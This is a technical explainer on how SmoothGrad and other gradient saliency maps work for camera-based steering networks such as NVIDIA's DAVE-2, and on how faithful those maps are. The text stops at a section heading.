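# SmoothGrad saliency maps for convolutional steering networks: how they are made and how far they can be trusted

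## Steering networks and the maps used to explain them

SmoothGrad estimates which pixels of an image most affect a neural network's output. It measures the network's sensitivity to each pixel on several noisy copies of the image, then averages the results into a saliency map, which scores every pixel by its importance to the output. Researchers have applied SmoothGrad to steering networks, which are convolutional networks that take a camera image of the road and output a steering angle. They often present the maps as showing what the network attends to, and some use them to predict when a car will leave the road. A map can look right but misrepresent the network, so it needs checking against the network's behaviour.

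### Learning to steer from human drivers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the function's outputs come close to a set of example answers. To collect examples for a steering network, a camera records the road while the car logs a human driver's steering. The network then learns to reproduce the steering from the images. Engineers call this behavioural cloning, or imitation learning. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the dominant approach in end-to-end driving, where one network replaces the usual chain of separate programs for perception, planning and control.

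The idea of steering with a neural network goes back to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a very small network that steered a vehicle on public roads. DAVE, a 50-centimetre robot car funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, followed in 2003. In 2015 the chipmaker NVIDIA hired two of DAVE's developers to try the same approach on real cars, as Bojarski, Chen and colleagues recount in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020). The result was DAVE-2, later renamed PilotNet, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

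By March 2016 NVIDIA had about 72 hours of driving, most of it from New Jersey, in sun, rain, snow and fog. The engineers kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, took ten frames from each second, and raised the share of curves to offset a bias towards driving straight. Their target for each frame was 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. This quantity does not depend on the geometry of the particular car, and it passes smoothly through zero on a straight road, where r itself would be infinite. Training then minimised the mean squared error

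L = (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ the steering command that goes with it, f(xᵢ) the network's output and N the number of images.

Human driving alone provides poor training examples, because people rarely drift out of their lane and so rarely show how to get back. A network that makes a small error soon faces images unlike any in its training data. NVIDIA therefore added images from two side cameras, along with artificially shifted and rotated views, and paired each with a steering command that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. An early test robot trained only on shifted views followed a path for a few tens of metres before wandering off, but it stayed on the path after the engineers added rotated views.

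This procedure trains the network on one steering value per image, without labelling lane markings. Any pattern that regularly accompanies the human's steering can therefore reduce the error, whether or not it has anything to do with the road. Two episodes in NVIDIA's history look like examples of this. The original DAVE robot seemed to drive towards the sun whenever it was low on the horizon. In 2017 a demonstration car, trained partly on the demonstration course in Las Vegas, failed to stay in its lanes after the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the track. The weather had also cleared, so the light may account for some of that failure. Retraining with more varied light and surroundings fixed it. The main practical reason for wanting a map is to find such dependencies before the surroundings change.

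### DAVE-2 layer by layer

DAVE-2 takes one colour image, 66 pixels high and 200 wide, and passes it through a series of layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. The first layer only rescales the pixel values, and training does not change how it does this.

Five convolutional layers follow. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and writes the sum of the products into a new grid, the feature map. For example, a kernel with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right gives large values at vertical edges. Each of the 24 kernels in DAVE-2's first convolutional layer covers 5 × 5 pixels in three colour planes, so it has 75 weights plus one constant. The kernels move two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), so the output has roughly half the height and width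 of the input.

Between layers, networks of this type apply a simple function to every value, usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without a nonlinear function like this, the layers together would compute a single weighted sum of the pixels, and a given pixel would have the same influence in every image.

The last convolutional layer feeds a series of fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. These layers produce 100, 50, 10 and finally one value, the steering command. The table shows the standard version. The kernel sizes and strides come from Bojarski and colleagues, and the numbers of feature maps come from *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018), whose network closely follows NVIDIA's. The remaining figures follow by arithmetic.

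| Layer | Kernel, stride | Output (height × width × maps) | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | – | 66 × 200 × 3 | 0 |
| Convolution 1 | 5 × 5, 2 | 31 × 98 × 24 | 1,824 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5, 2 | 14 × 47 × 36 | 21,636 |
| Convolution 3 | 5 × 5, 2 | 5 × 22 × 48 | 43,248 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3, 1 | 3 × 20 × 64 | 27,712 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3, 1 | 1 × 18 × 64 | 36,928 |
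| Fully connected 1 | – | 100 | 115,300 |
| Fully connected 2 | – | 50 | 5,050 |
| Fully connected 3 | – | 10 | 510 |
| Output | – | 1 | 11 |

The total of 252,219 parameters agrees with NVIDIA's figure of 250 thousand. By the fifth convolution, the image has shrunk to a single row of 18 positions. A map built from that layer alone could show where a cue was along the width of the road scene, but not whether it was in the sky or on the asphalt. This is one reason to use methods that go back to the pixels.

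NVIDIA's engineers roughly intended the convolutional layers to find the road and the fully connected layers to steer, but they note that training adjusts all the layers together, so the two jobs cannot be cleanly divided between them.

Researchers also use the name DAVE-2 for somewhat different networks. In *DeepPicar*, Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues (2017) built a replica for a toy car. They removed an extra fully connected layer from the open-source code they started with, because they found it had about 1.3 million parameters, several times as many as NVIDIA's entire network. Other groups kept an additional layer, so a finding about the maps of one "DAVE-2" may not hold exactly for another.

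### Gradients, saliency maps and the word "attention"

The derivative of the steering angle with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the angle changes when only that pixel changes by a tiny amount. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 moves the angle by 0.002 degrees, the derivative is about 0.2 degrees per unit of brightness. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for every pixel in every colour plane, or 39,600 numbers for DAVE-2's input. Combining the colour planes and displaying the result as an image gives the simplest saliency map. Other saliency maps use different arithmetic, but all assign a score to each location in the image. A reply on the forum page for NVIDIA's *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* confirms that DAVE-2 has no memory of earlier frames, so a map of one frame covers all the input that could have affected the steering decision.

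Papers on driving often call a saliency map an attention map. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for maps that highlight the pixels that most influence a trained network's output. Computing the map does not change the network, and DAVE-2 has no attention component.

Some other driving networks contain a map of their own. An attention layer computes a grid of weights, multiplies the image features by them and passes the result on, so the weights affect the steering. The weights alone do not show what the network uses, because later layers determine what happens to the features that get through. The weights can also mislead. The maps from *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020), a driving network with attention built in, were sparse and mostly sensible, but in some scenes they failed to capture the correct cause of the car's behaviour.

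Human attention is a separate matter, which researchers measure with eye trackers. For *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents* (2021), drivers watched traffic videos while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers blurred the gaze points into heat maps and compared these with maps from Grad-CAM, a gradient method that works from the last convolutional layer. A close match shows that the network's map resembles human gaze, but it doesn't show whether the network's output depends on the highlighted places.

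### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that researchers often conflate: plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They wrote about language models, but the distinction applies directly to steering networks, where a saliency map is faithful to the degree that it shows what the steering angle depends on.

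Suppose a network has learned to steer by the shadow that a wall casts along the right-hand edge of the road. Editing the shadow out of the image changes the steering angle sharply, while editing out the lane markings hardly changes it. If the saliency map highlights the lane markings, it is plausible, because people steer by markings, but unfaithful, because the network steers by the shadow. The car will fail on the first cloudy day, when there is no shadow, and nothing in the map would lead anyone to expect this. A faithful map would highlight the shadow, which people would probably take for an error in the map.

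The example is invented, but a milder version appears in the driving literature. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites earlier work in which Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving system had never used.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who could tell by eye whether a map was faithful would already understand the network and would not need the map. This rules out much of the validation in driving research, including comparisons with drivers' gaze and remarks that the highlighted regions make sense. They also warn against treating usefulness as proof of faithfulness. In their thought experiment, a program highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users quickly learn when to trust the model, even though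 the highlights are unrelated to how it works. Similarly, a saliency map could help to predict a steering failure without being faithful.

They doubt that any method will ever be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring this an open problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary from one task or model to the next.

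### From NVIDIA's masks to SmoothGrad

The first maps for DAVE-2 came from *VisualBackProp* (2016), an NVIDIA method that uses feature maps instead of gradients. It is based on the idea that deep feature maps contain mostly relevant information but at low resolution, while shallow ones contain fine detail but also much irrelevant information. The method averages the feature maps within each convolutional layer, enlarges the deepest average to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two, and repeats this until it reaches the image. A location therefore scores highly only if it is active at every depth.

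Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, applied this method to PilotNet. The masks highlighted lane lines, the bases of parked cars and the grass at the edge of an unmarked road, but not a crosswalk line. To test the masks beyond visual inspection, the team also shifted the highlighted regions sideways and recorded how the steering changed.

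However, *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) points out that the method ignores the fully connected layers. Those layers determine whether an active feature turns the wheel left, right or not at all, so two networks with identical convolutional layers and opposite steering would produce the same mask. A gradient is computed from the steering angle back through every layer, so it avoids this problem, though it may have others.

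Even so, driving researchers kept using NVIDIA's method, VisualBackProp, for some years. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a second network on VisualBackProp masks to estimate PilotNet's steering error, an early attempt to use maps as a warning signal. A year later, Tampuu and colleagues found "no notable application" of gradient-based maps in end-to-end driving, although such maps were popular in other fields.

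The first use of SmoothGrad in steering research appears to be ThirdEye, a 2022 failure predictor that Stocco and colleagues tested on DAVE-2 in a driving simulator. They said they preferred SmoothGrad to Grad-CAM because it also works for networks that output a number instead of a category.

By 2025 researchers were also building driving models that combine vision with language. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* argues for designs that produce an action together with a verbal reason for it. Compared with these models, a network with 250 thousand parameters is mainly a test case for research, small enough to retrain and probe with little computing power.

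## What the gradient of a steering angle measures

Most saliency methods come from image classification, where a network scores every category and outputs the one with the highest score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the method, defines the basic map for a category c as the derivative of its score S_c with respect to each pixel. The score measures evidence for the category, so a positive derivative is easy to interpret. For the category "gazelle", it means that brightening the pixel increases the evidence for a gazelle.

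A steering network predicts an angle instead of scoring categories. PilotNet has a single output, which can be positive or negative, and, as Mohseni and colleagues point out, it lacks the softmax layer that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. The gradient calculation is the same as for a classifier; the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* treats regression, which means predicting a quantity instead of a category, as the case where the list of outputs has length one. But the gradient of a steering angle means something different, and a drawing method copied from classifiers can discard half of it.

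### Left, right and straight on

*Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) gives the usual convention, in which left turns are negative and right turns positive. A positive gradient then means that brightening the pixel moves the steering command to the right, and a negative gradient means that it moves the command to the left. The change is relative to the current command. If the network is steering 10 degrees left and a pixel has a gradient of +2 degrees per unit of brightness, brightening that pixel by 0.1 changes the command to 9.8 degrees left. Darkening has the reverse effect, so a shadow on the same pixel would move the command further left.

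Tools written for classifiers often draw only the positive gradients. On a steering network this shows the rightward influences and leaves out the leftward ones. *Visualizations for regressing wheel steering angles in self driving cars with Keras* (2016), a blog post about a network modelled on NVIDIA's, deals with this by changing the quantity it differentiates. For right turns of more than 5 degrees it uses the angle y, and for left turns of more than 5 degrees it uses −y. In between, it uses 1/|y|, which grows as the wheel approaches the centre. The chain rule gives

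∂(1/|y|)/∂xᵢ = −(sign(y)/y²) · ∂y/∂xᵢ

The factor in front is the same for every location in the frame, so the third map is the ordinary gradient with its sign chosen so that positive values mark places where a stronger signal would make the car steer straighter. The blog post applies this to the last convolutional layer, as Grad-CAM does, but the algebra is the same for pixels.

notebook.community's *Visualizing attention on self driving car*, a tutorial that uses a toy car, offers three maps: what would increase the angle, what would decrease it and what maintains it. The first uses positive gradients and the second uses negative ones with the sign reversed. For the third, the tutorial draws 1/|∂y/∂xᵢ|, which is largest where the gradient is close to zero. This is a poor guide to what holds the wheel in place, because the gradient is also close to zero wherever the network ignores the image.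 A patch of sky with a gradient of 0.001 would score 1,000, and a lane marking with a gradient of 0.5 would score 2.

In the tutorial's example, the network's output was −0.93, a left turn. The author concluded from the "maintain" map, drawn with Grad-CAM, that an object in the right-hand corner was mostly responsible. As a check, the author edited the lane marking out of the photograph. The output became −0.999, so the network did not need the marking to turn left. Showing that it turned because of the object would require a second edit that removes the object.

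### Sensitivity and contribution

Suppose a very simple steering network looks at two patches of the image, the left lane marking with brightness L and the right one with brightness R, and computes

y = 0.5L − 0.5R

Each marking makes the network steer away from it. When both are equally clear, with L = R = 0.8, their effects cancel and the car goes straight. The gradient is +0.5 for the left marking and −0.5 for the right. Multiplying each gradient by the brightness of its patch, a method called gradient times input, gives +0.4 and −0.4, which add up to the steering command of zero.

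| Image | Steering y | Gradient (L, R) | Gradient × input (L, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both markings clear: L = 0.8, R = 0.8 | 0 | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.4, −0.4 |
| Left marking faded: L = 0.2, R = 0.8 | −0.3 | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.1, −0.4 |
| Both markings faded: L = 0.2, R = 0.2 | 0 | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.1, −0.1 |

The gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the angle would change if a patch changed. Gradient times input estimates contribution, or how much of the current angle a patch produced. In the second row the car veers left because the left marking has faded, yet the gradient is the same as in the first row. A real network is not linear, so its gradient varies from image to image, but it still describes how the angle could change and doesn't explain the current angle.

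Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, put this in terms of a network that detects cars. Its gradient answers the question of what would make the image more or less a car, when a user probably wants to know what makes it a car at all. They also show what a map of squared gradients adds up to:

Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² = ‖∇f‖²

The total is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes near this image. In the two-patch example it is 0.5 in every row, whatever the car is doing. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) likewise warns that a sensitivity map shows which pixels to change, not which ones were decisive for the prediction.

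An engineer needs the sensitivity to study the effect of glare on the windscreen, because glare changes brightness, and the contributions to investigate why the car swerved. In the two-patch network, blacking out a patch subtracts its contribution from the steering. Without the left marking, for example, the first row's steering would fall from 0 to −0.4.

For DAVE-2 this equality is only approximate, because each of its kernels has a constant term. Montavon and colleagues show that gradient times input adds up exactly to the output in ReLU networks without such terms. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. The scores then add up to the difference between the two outputs, even when the network has constant terms.

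The choice of reference image can change even the sign of a contribution. Gradient times input implicitly compares the image with a black one. With a uniform grey reference of 0.5, each contribution in the two-patch network is the gradient times the difference from 0.5. When the left marking is faded, the contributions are 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.15 for the left marking and −0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = −0.15 for the right. They still add up to −0.3, but the left marking, which pushed the car slightly right when the reference was black, now pushes it left. Both results are correct, because a faded marking steers the car away from the line more than no marking would, but less than a medium-grey one would.

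Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that users who want a predicted quantity explained should say which value to compare it with. A predicted quantity has no natural point of comparison like a classifier's decision boundary between "cat" and "not a cat". In their example, one buyer at an auction bids 1,100 and another bids 900. If the question is why the item sold for 1,100 rather than 0, the two buyers share the credit about equally. If the question is why it sold for more than the seller's base price of 1,000, only the first buyer matters.

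On a long bend, the network might output about 12 degrees in frame after frame and then 14 in one of them. To explain the extra 2 degrees, the engineer would have to set the reference at 12. With a reference of zero, which seems the obvious choice because it means straight ahead, the explanation would cover the full 14 degrees and mostly describe the bend.

Letzgus and colleagues also want the scores to keep the unit of the prediction, so that each patch's score is a number of degrees and all the scores add up to the predicted angle. Gradients don't meet this requirement because their unit is degrees per unit of brightness. Rescaling them to add up to the angle would not turn them into contributions. For these reasons, the researchers generally discourage applying classifier methods to regression models unchanged.

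The choice of reference can reverse a finding. In *XpertAI*, Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024) studied a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, and looked at people it judged to be over 77. A standard map of the whole prediction hid the role of the mouth. When they explained only the part of the prediction above 77, the area around the mouth turned negative, meaning it lowered the estimate. They checked this by covering parts of the faces with the same parts of an average face, which was therefore younger. Younger eyes consistently lowered the predicted age, but younger mouths raised it in many cases, as the second map implied.

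### Why a hard turn can produce a faint map

A designer can keep the steering command within the range of the wheel by passing the network's last sum, u, through a squashing function. With y = 25·tanh(u), for example, the command never exceeds 25 degrees in either direction. The gradient at each pixel is then

∂y/∂xᵢ = 25(1 − tanh²(u)) · ∂u/∂xᵢ

When the car is going straight, u is 0 and the factor multiplying the gradient of u is 25. In a hard turn with u = 2, the command is 24.1 degrees, close to the limit, and the factor is about 1.8. A cue with the same influence on u therefore has a gradient 14 times smaller in the hard turn, even though such cues produced the turn. This is saturation, which Smilkov and colleagues describe as a feature having a strong effect globally but a small derivative locally.

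The factor is the same for all pixels, so it dims the map without altering its pattern. Rescaling each frame's map for display hides the dimming. But the dimming affects comparisons of overall map strength between frames, because the strength would drop in every hard turn, even if nothing had gone wrong.

This applies only to networks with a squashed output. DAVE-2's last layer is a plain weighted sum, so its maps do not fade in this way. Individual cues can still saturate inside the network. *Saliency Maps* gives an example with a ReLU, h = max(0, 1 − a − b), where a and b are the strengths of two cues. If both are 0.8, then 1 − a − b is −0.6, so h is 0 and stays there when either cue changes slightly. The gradient for both cues is therefore zero, even though removing one would raise h to 0.2 and removing both would raise it to 1. Two lane markings could disappear from a gradient map for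 this reason if either alone is enough to keep the car in its lane.

### Turning the numbers into a picture

Turning the signed gradients into a picture involves several choices, and Smilkov and colleagues found that these can greatly affect the impression a map makes.

Dropping the signs is one of them. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggest this is because a ball gives negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive gradients when it is bright on a dark one. For handwritten digits, which are always white in their data, the sign was informative. Road scenes fall in between, because lane paint is nearly always lighter than asphalt, but cars and verges may be lighter or darker than their surroundings. In the two-patch example, absolute values give both markings a score of 0.5. A network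 with the opposite signs, y = −0.5L + 0.5R, would produce an identical map, even though it would steer towards the nearest clear marking and off the road.

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, asked 10 people to rank four versions of such maps for object detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each object they find. The maps showed what determined the position of a box's edge. On a scale from 1 for best to 4 for worst, participants gave positive values alone an average rank of 2.06, both signs in different colours 2.39, absolute values 2.55 and negative values alone 3.01. These ranks are evidence about plausibility, since participants judged which version best explained the box to them. The result also depends on the fact that positive values marked the features that expand the box, which tend to lie at the object's outer edges, where people would look for them. Neither direction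 of steering has a similar advantage, so the two-colour version is the safer choice for a steering network.

To get one number per pixel, the program must also merge the three colour gradients. *ODSmoothGrad*, by Gwon and Howell, describes the original method for classifiers, which keeps the largest of the three absolute values. When the scores are contributions to the output, Montavon and colleagues add them instead. The results can differ sharply. If the gradients are +0.3 for red, −0.3 for green and 0 for blue, the largest absolute value is 0.3 but the sum is 0. The network's output then changes with the hue of that pixel but not with its grey brightness, which is what a faint neutral shadow would alter. A map of the largest absolute value would suggest that the shadow matters.

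A few pixels typically have far larger gradients than the rest. If these set the scale, the map may be almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. DAVE-2's input has 13,200 pixels, so capping draws the top 132 at the same intensity. These could fill a patch of 11 × 12 pixels, about the size of a distant car. The map doesn't show whether they are slightly more influential than the other pixels or a hundred times more.

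Some researchers multiply the map by the image before displaying it (gradient times input), which makes it look simpler and sharper. Smilkov and colleagues caution that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, since a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. Multiplying also erases pixels with a value of zero, however sensitive the network is to them. Which pixels are zero depends on how the input was scaled. Du and colleagues converted brightness from the range 0 to 255 to the range −1 to 1. On that scale zero is a medium grey, so multiplying would erase asphalt of that shade and reverse the sign of the gradient at darker pixels.

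Many programs stretch each frame's map to fill the range from black to white. A map whose largest gradient is 5 degrees per unit of brightness then looks as vivid as one whose largest gradient is 0.05. This makes it easier to see where the gradients are, but hides how strongly the network responds to the image. A video of rescaled maps could show bright, shifting highlights even for a network that steers almost straight regardless of what is in front of it.

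### Evidence from box coordinates

Researchers have tested gradient maps of predicted quantities more thoroughly on object detectors than on steering networks. For each object, a detector outputs a class and four numbers for the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box around it, and each of these numbers has its own gradient.

Gwon and Howell computed SmoothGrad maps for all four outputs, averaging 20 noisy copies with a noise level of 0.05. To validate the maps, they divided the true outline of each object into thirds. For the left edge, for example, they measured how much of the highlighted area fell in the left third of the object and how much fell in the middle. They report significant overlap with the expected thirds. The maps for different outputs of one network thus differ in a sensible way, but the test assumes that the detector finds an object's left edge by looking at the left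 of the object. If it relied on the background or the opposite side, a faithful map would get a low score.

In *DExT*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing faithfulness. They deleted pixels in the order a map ranked them, or added them in that order to a blurred image, and measured how much the box still overlapped its original position and how confident the detector was in the category. On three detectors, they compared integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative values as they pass back through the network, each with and without SmoothGrad's averaging.

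Averaging improved the rank of integrated gradients in all 24 comparisons. It improved the rank of guided backpropagation in 10 of 12 comparisons for the category but in only 6 of 12 for the box. Padmanabhan and colleagues judged the box maps of one detector, Faster R-CNN, unfaithful whichever method they used. The 52 people in their user study still preferred the averaged maps overall, and the ranking was similar for boxes and categories separately. So SmoothGrad's benefit on category scores may not extend to a predicted quantity, even where people like the maps just as much.

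### Raw-gradient maps of steering networks

Du and colleagues published some of the few maps of this type for NVIDIA's architecture. They trained the network on driving footage released by Udacity, an online-education company, using three levels of augmentation (artificial changes to the training images). With minimal augmentation, the map highlighted the lane markings. With moderate augmentation, it highlighted more of the markings but looked noisier. With heavy augmentation, which included large rotations and shadows, it was almost empty.

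They connect these pictures to the networks' accuracy. The root-mean-square error was 0.09 with minimal augmentation, 0.10 with moderate and 0.19 with heavy; always steering straight ahead would have scored 0.21. The link is believable for the heavily augmented network, because if the output hardly depends on the image, the gradients must be small almost everywhere. But a few extreme pixels on an uncapped scale would also leave a map nearly black. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the small difference between 0.09 and 0.10.

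Their other two networks weaken the connection further. One processed short sequences of frames, and its maps had highlights around road markings, other vehicles and the vehicles' shadows. These highlights changed from frame to frame. The other was ResNet50, a network of nearly 25 million parameters that had first been trained to classify photographs. Its map had some highlights on the road markings, along with regularly spaced blotches that Du and colleagues thought might be artefacts of the architecture. ResNet50 had the lowest error on the test images, at 0.071, compared with 0.099 for NVIDIA's network and 0.112 for the one that used sequences. The most accurate network therefore had the map that least matched the researchers' expectations. Either it steered well using cues that people would not choose, or the map misrepresented how it steered, and we can't tell which from the map alone.

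*Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (2022) compares a steering network with and without added attention layers. It reports that the original sometimes focused on one side of the road, while the modified version also covered the centre and the other side. The method takes the maximum of the network's output before computing the gradient, a step inherited from classifiers that does nothing when the output is a single angle. The maps run from black through red to yellow, with no separate colours for left and right, and the researchers blended them with the photograph at a ratio of 0.75. The photograph would produce crisp lane lines in the blended image whatever the gradient was.

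The toy-car tutorial's author called its three raw-gradient maps "anti-climactic", said that this kind of map can be noisy, and switched to Grad-CAM.

Smilkov and colleagues consider two explanations for the scattered dots in such maps. The dots may accurately show that the network depends on pixels strewn across the image. Or the derivative may fluctuate so sharply, even between images a person cannot tell apart, that its value at one image is a poor guide to its value nearby. SmoothGrad's averaging addresses the second problem.

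## What averaging over noisy copies computes

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at one image with an average over many slightly different images. For a steering network f and a camera image x, it works as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a sample count n. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a noise level of 10% means σ = 0.1.
2. For every pixel in every colour plane, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add it to the pixel's value. DAVE-2's input needs 39,600 of these numbers.
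3. Run the network on this noisy copy and compute the gradient of the steering angle with respect to the copy's pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh noise until there are n gradients, then average them pixel by pixel.

As a formula, with εₖ for the noise in the k-th copy:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), εₖ ~ N(0, σ²I)

The network's weights stay the same throughout. The average keeps the unit and sign convention of the raw gradient, so a positive value still means brightening the pixel moves the steering command to the right. Decisions about signs, colours and scale come later, when a program draws the map.

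### The conjecture and its evidence

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the derivative's sharp fluctuations are essentially meaningless and cause much of the speckle. Ordinary training does nothing to make derivatives vary smoothly. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps where pieces meet.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" demonstrates how the derivatives fluctuate, using one photograph and one random noise pattern with a standard deviation of 0.01. The experiment moved from the clean photograph to the noisy one in small steps and recorded the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel. These derivatives changed by a large fraction of the biggest derivative in the image. Yet the first and last photographs looked identical, and the network classified every image along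 the way correctly.

This is good evidence that derivatives can fluctuate under changes to the image too small to see, though it covers one pixel in one photograph along one path. It does not show that the fluctuations are meaningless, a claim the researchers based on how the averaged maps looked. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from raw gradients or integrated gradients, most of all where the object had a plain background. By coherence they meant that the highlights fell on the object, so they were judging plausibility.

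"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" acknowledges that the speckle might be faithful and that averaging might sharpen the maps for some other reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

### The gradient of a blurred network

Mathematicians can describe what SmoothGrad computes without settling that question. Let f_σ(x) be the network's average output over all possible noise patterns:

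f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

If the image x changes slightly, every noisy copy of it changes by the same amount. The change in the average output is therefore the average of the changes in the individual outputs:

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as the number of copies grows. The equation holds for ReLU networks because their output has creases but no jumps, and a random copy has zero probability of landing exactly on a crease. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states the result for neural networks in general. SmoothGrad equals the raw gradient of a different model, which is the original convolved with Gaussian noise.

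With enough copies, a SmoothGrad map is thus the gradient map of f_σ rather than f. Suppose the network steers 3 degrees right on the clean image but averages 2 degrees right over the noisy copies. The map then shows how the 2-degree average would change with each pixel of the clean image. No car drives with f_σ, and the noisy copies are speckled images unlike anything in the training data.

The blur is across the space of possible images, so SmoothGrad doesn't mix neighbouring pixels in the photograph.

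A single ReLU shows the mechanism. Its output is max(0, w·x), where w is a list of weights, so its gradient is w when it is on and zero when it is off. SmoothGrad gives w multiplied by the share of noisy copies that switch it on. As the image moves across the crease, this share rises gradually from near 0 to near 1, passing one half at the crease itself, whereas the raw gradient jumps. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, proved that for one such layer, and for noise with a nearly normal distribution, averaging is equivalent to replacing the ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

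softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

A smaller β rounds the crease more, as a higher noise level does. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar-looking maps for those networks too. Softplus needs one pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

Averaging can also recover a cue that saturation hides. In the earlier example h = max(0, 1 − a − b), with both cues at 0.8, the raw gradient is zero. Noise with σ = 0.3 brings the sum of the cues below 1 in about 8% of copies, so SmoothGrad gives each cue a value of −0.08. With σ = 0.1 this happens in about one in 90,000 copies, so both cues stay missing from the map.

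### A worked example with one pixel

Let x be the brightness of one pixel, from 0 to 1, and let the output be

f(x) = 0.5x + 0.05·sin(40x)

The first term is a steady trend that raises the output by 0.5 over the full range of brightness. The second is a ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.05 and repeats every 0.157. The raw slope is

f′(x) = 0.5 + 2·cos(40x)

The raw gradient swings between −1.5 and 2.5 because the ripple is small but steep. At many brightness levels, it has the opposite sign to the trend.

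For normally distributed noise, the average of cos(40(x + ε)) is cos(40x) multiplied by exp(−40²σ²/2). SmoothGrad therefore gives

SG(x) = 0.5 + 2·exp(−800σ²)·cos(40x)

| Noise level σ | Share of the swing that remains | Range of the averaged slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 100% | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 92% | −1.35 to 2.35 |
| 0.02 | 73% | −0.95 to 1.95 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.499 to 0.501 |

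At σ = 0.05 the slope is 0.5 ± 0.27, and at σ = 0.1 it is almost exactly 0.5 everywhere. If the ripple is an accident of training, this is the result SmoothGrad was meant to produce.

The size of the change in the image determines whether the averaged slope of 0.5 or the raw gradient of 2.5 is more accurate. Starting from x = 0, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the output by 0.0245. The raw gradient predicts 0.025, while the averaged slope predicts only 0.005. Brightening the pixel by 0.157, one full ripple, raises the output by 0.079. The averaged slope predicts this correctly, but the raw gradient predicts 0.39, about five times the actual increase.

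The same averaging also erases a real dependence on fine detail. If the trend is removed and the ripple is enlarged until it moves the steering by 5 degrees either way, changing the brightness by 0.08 can turn the wheel by 10 degrees. The raw gradient reaches 200 degrees per unit of brightness, but SmoothGrad at σ = 0.1 never exceeds 0.07, so the pixel would look irrelevant.

Averaging cancels responses that rise and fall back within the range of the noise, but it preserves a net change, even an abrupt one, and spreads it out. If the output rises by 1 degree as the brightness goes from 0.50 to 0.51 and then stays constant, the raw gradient is 100 inside that interval and zero outside it. With σ = 0.1, the SmoothGrad value is about 4 in the middle of the interval and declines gradually on either side.

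### The slope of a best-fitting line

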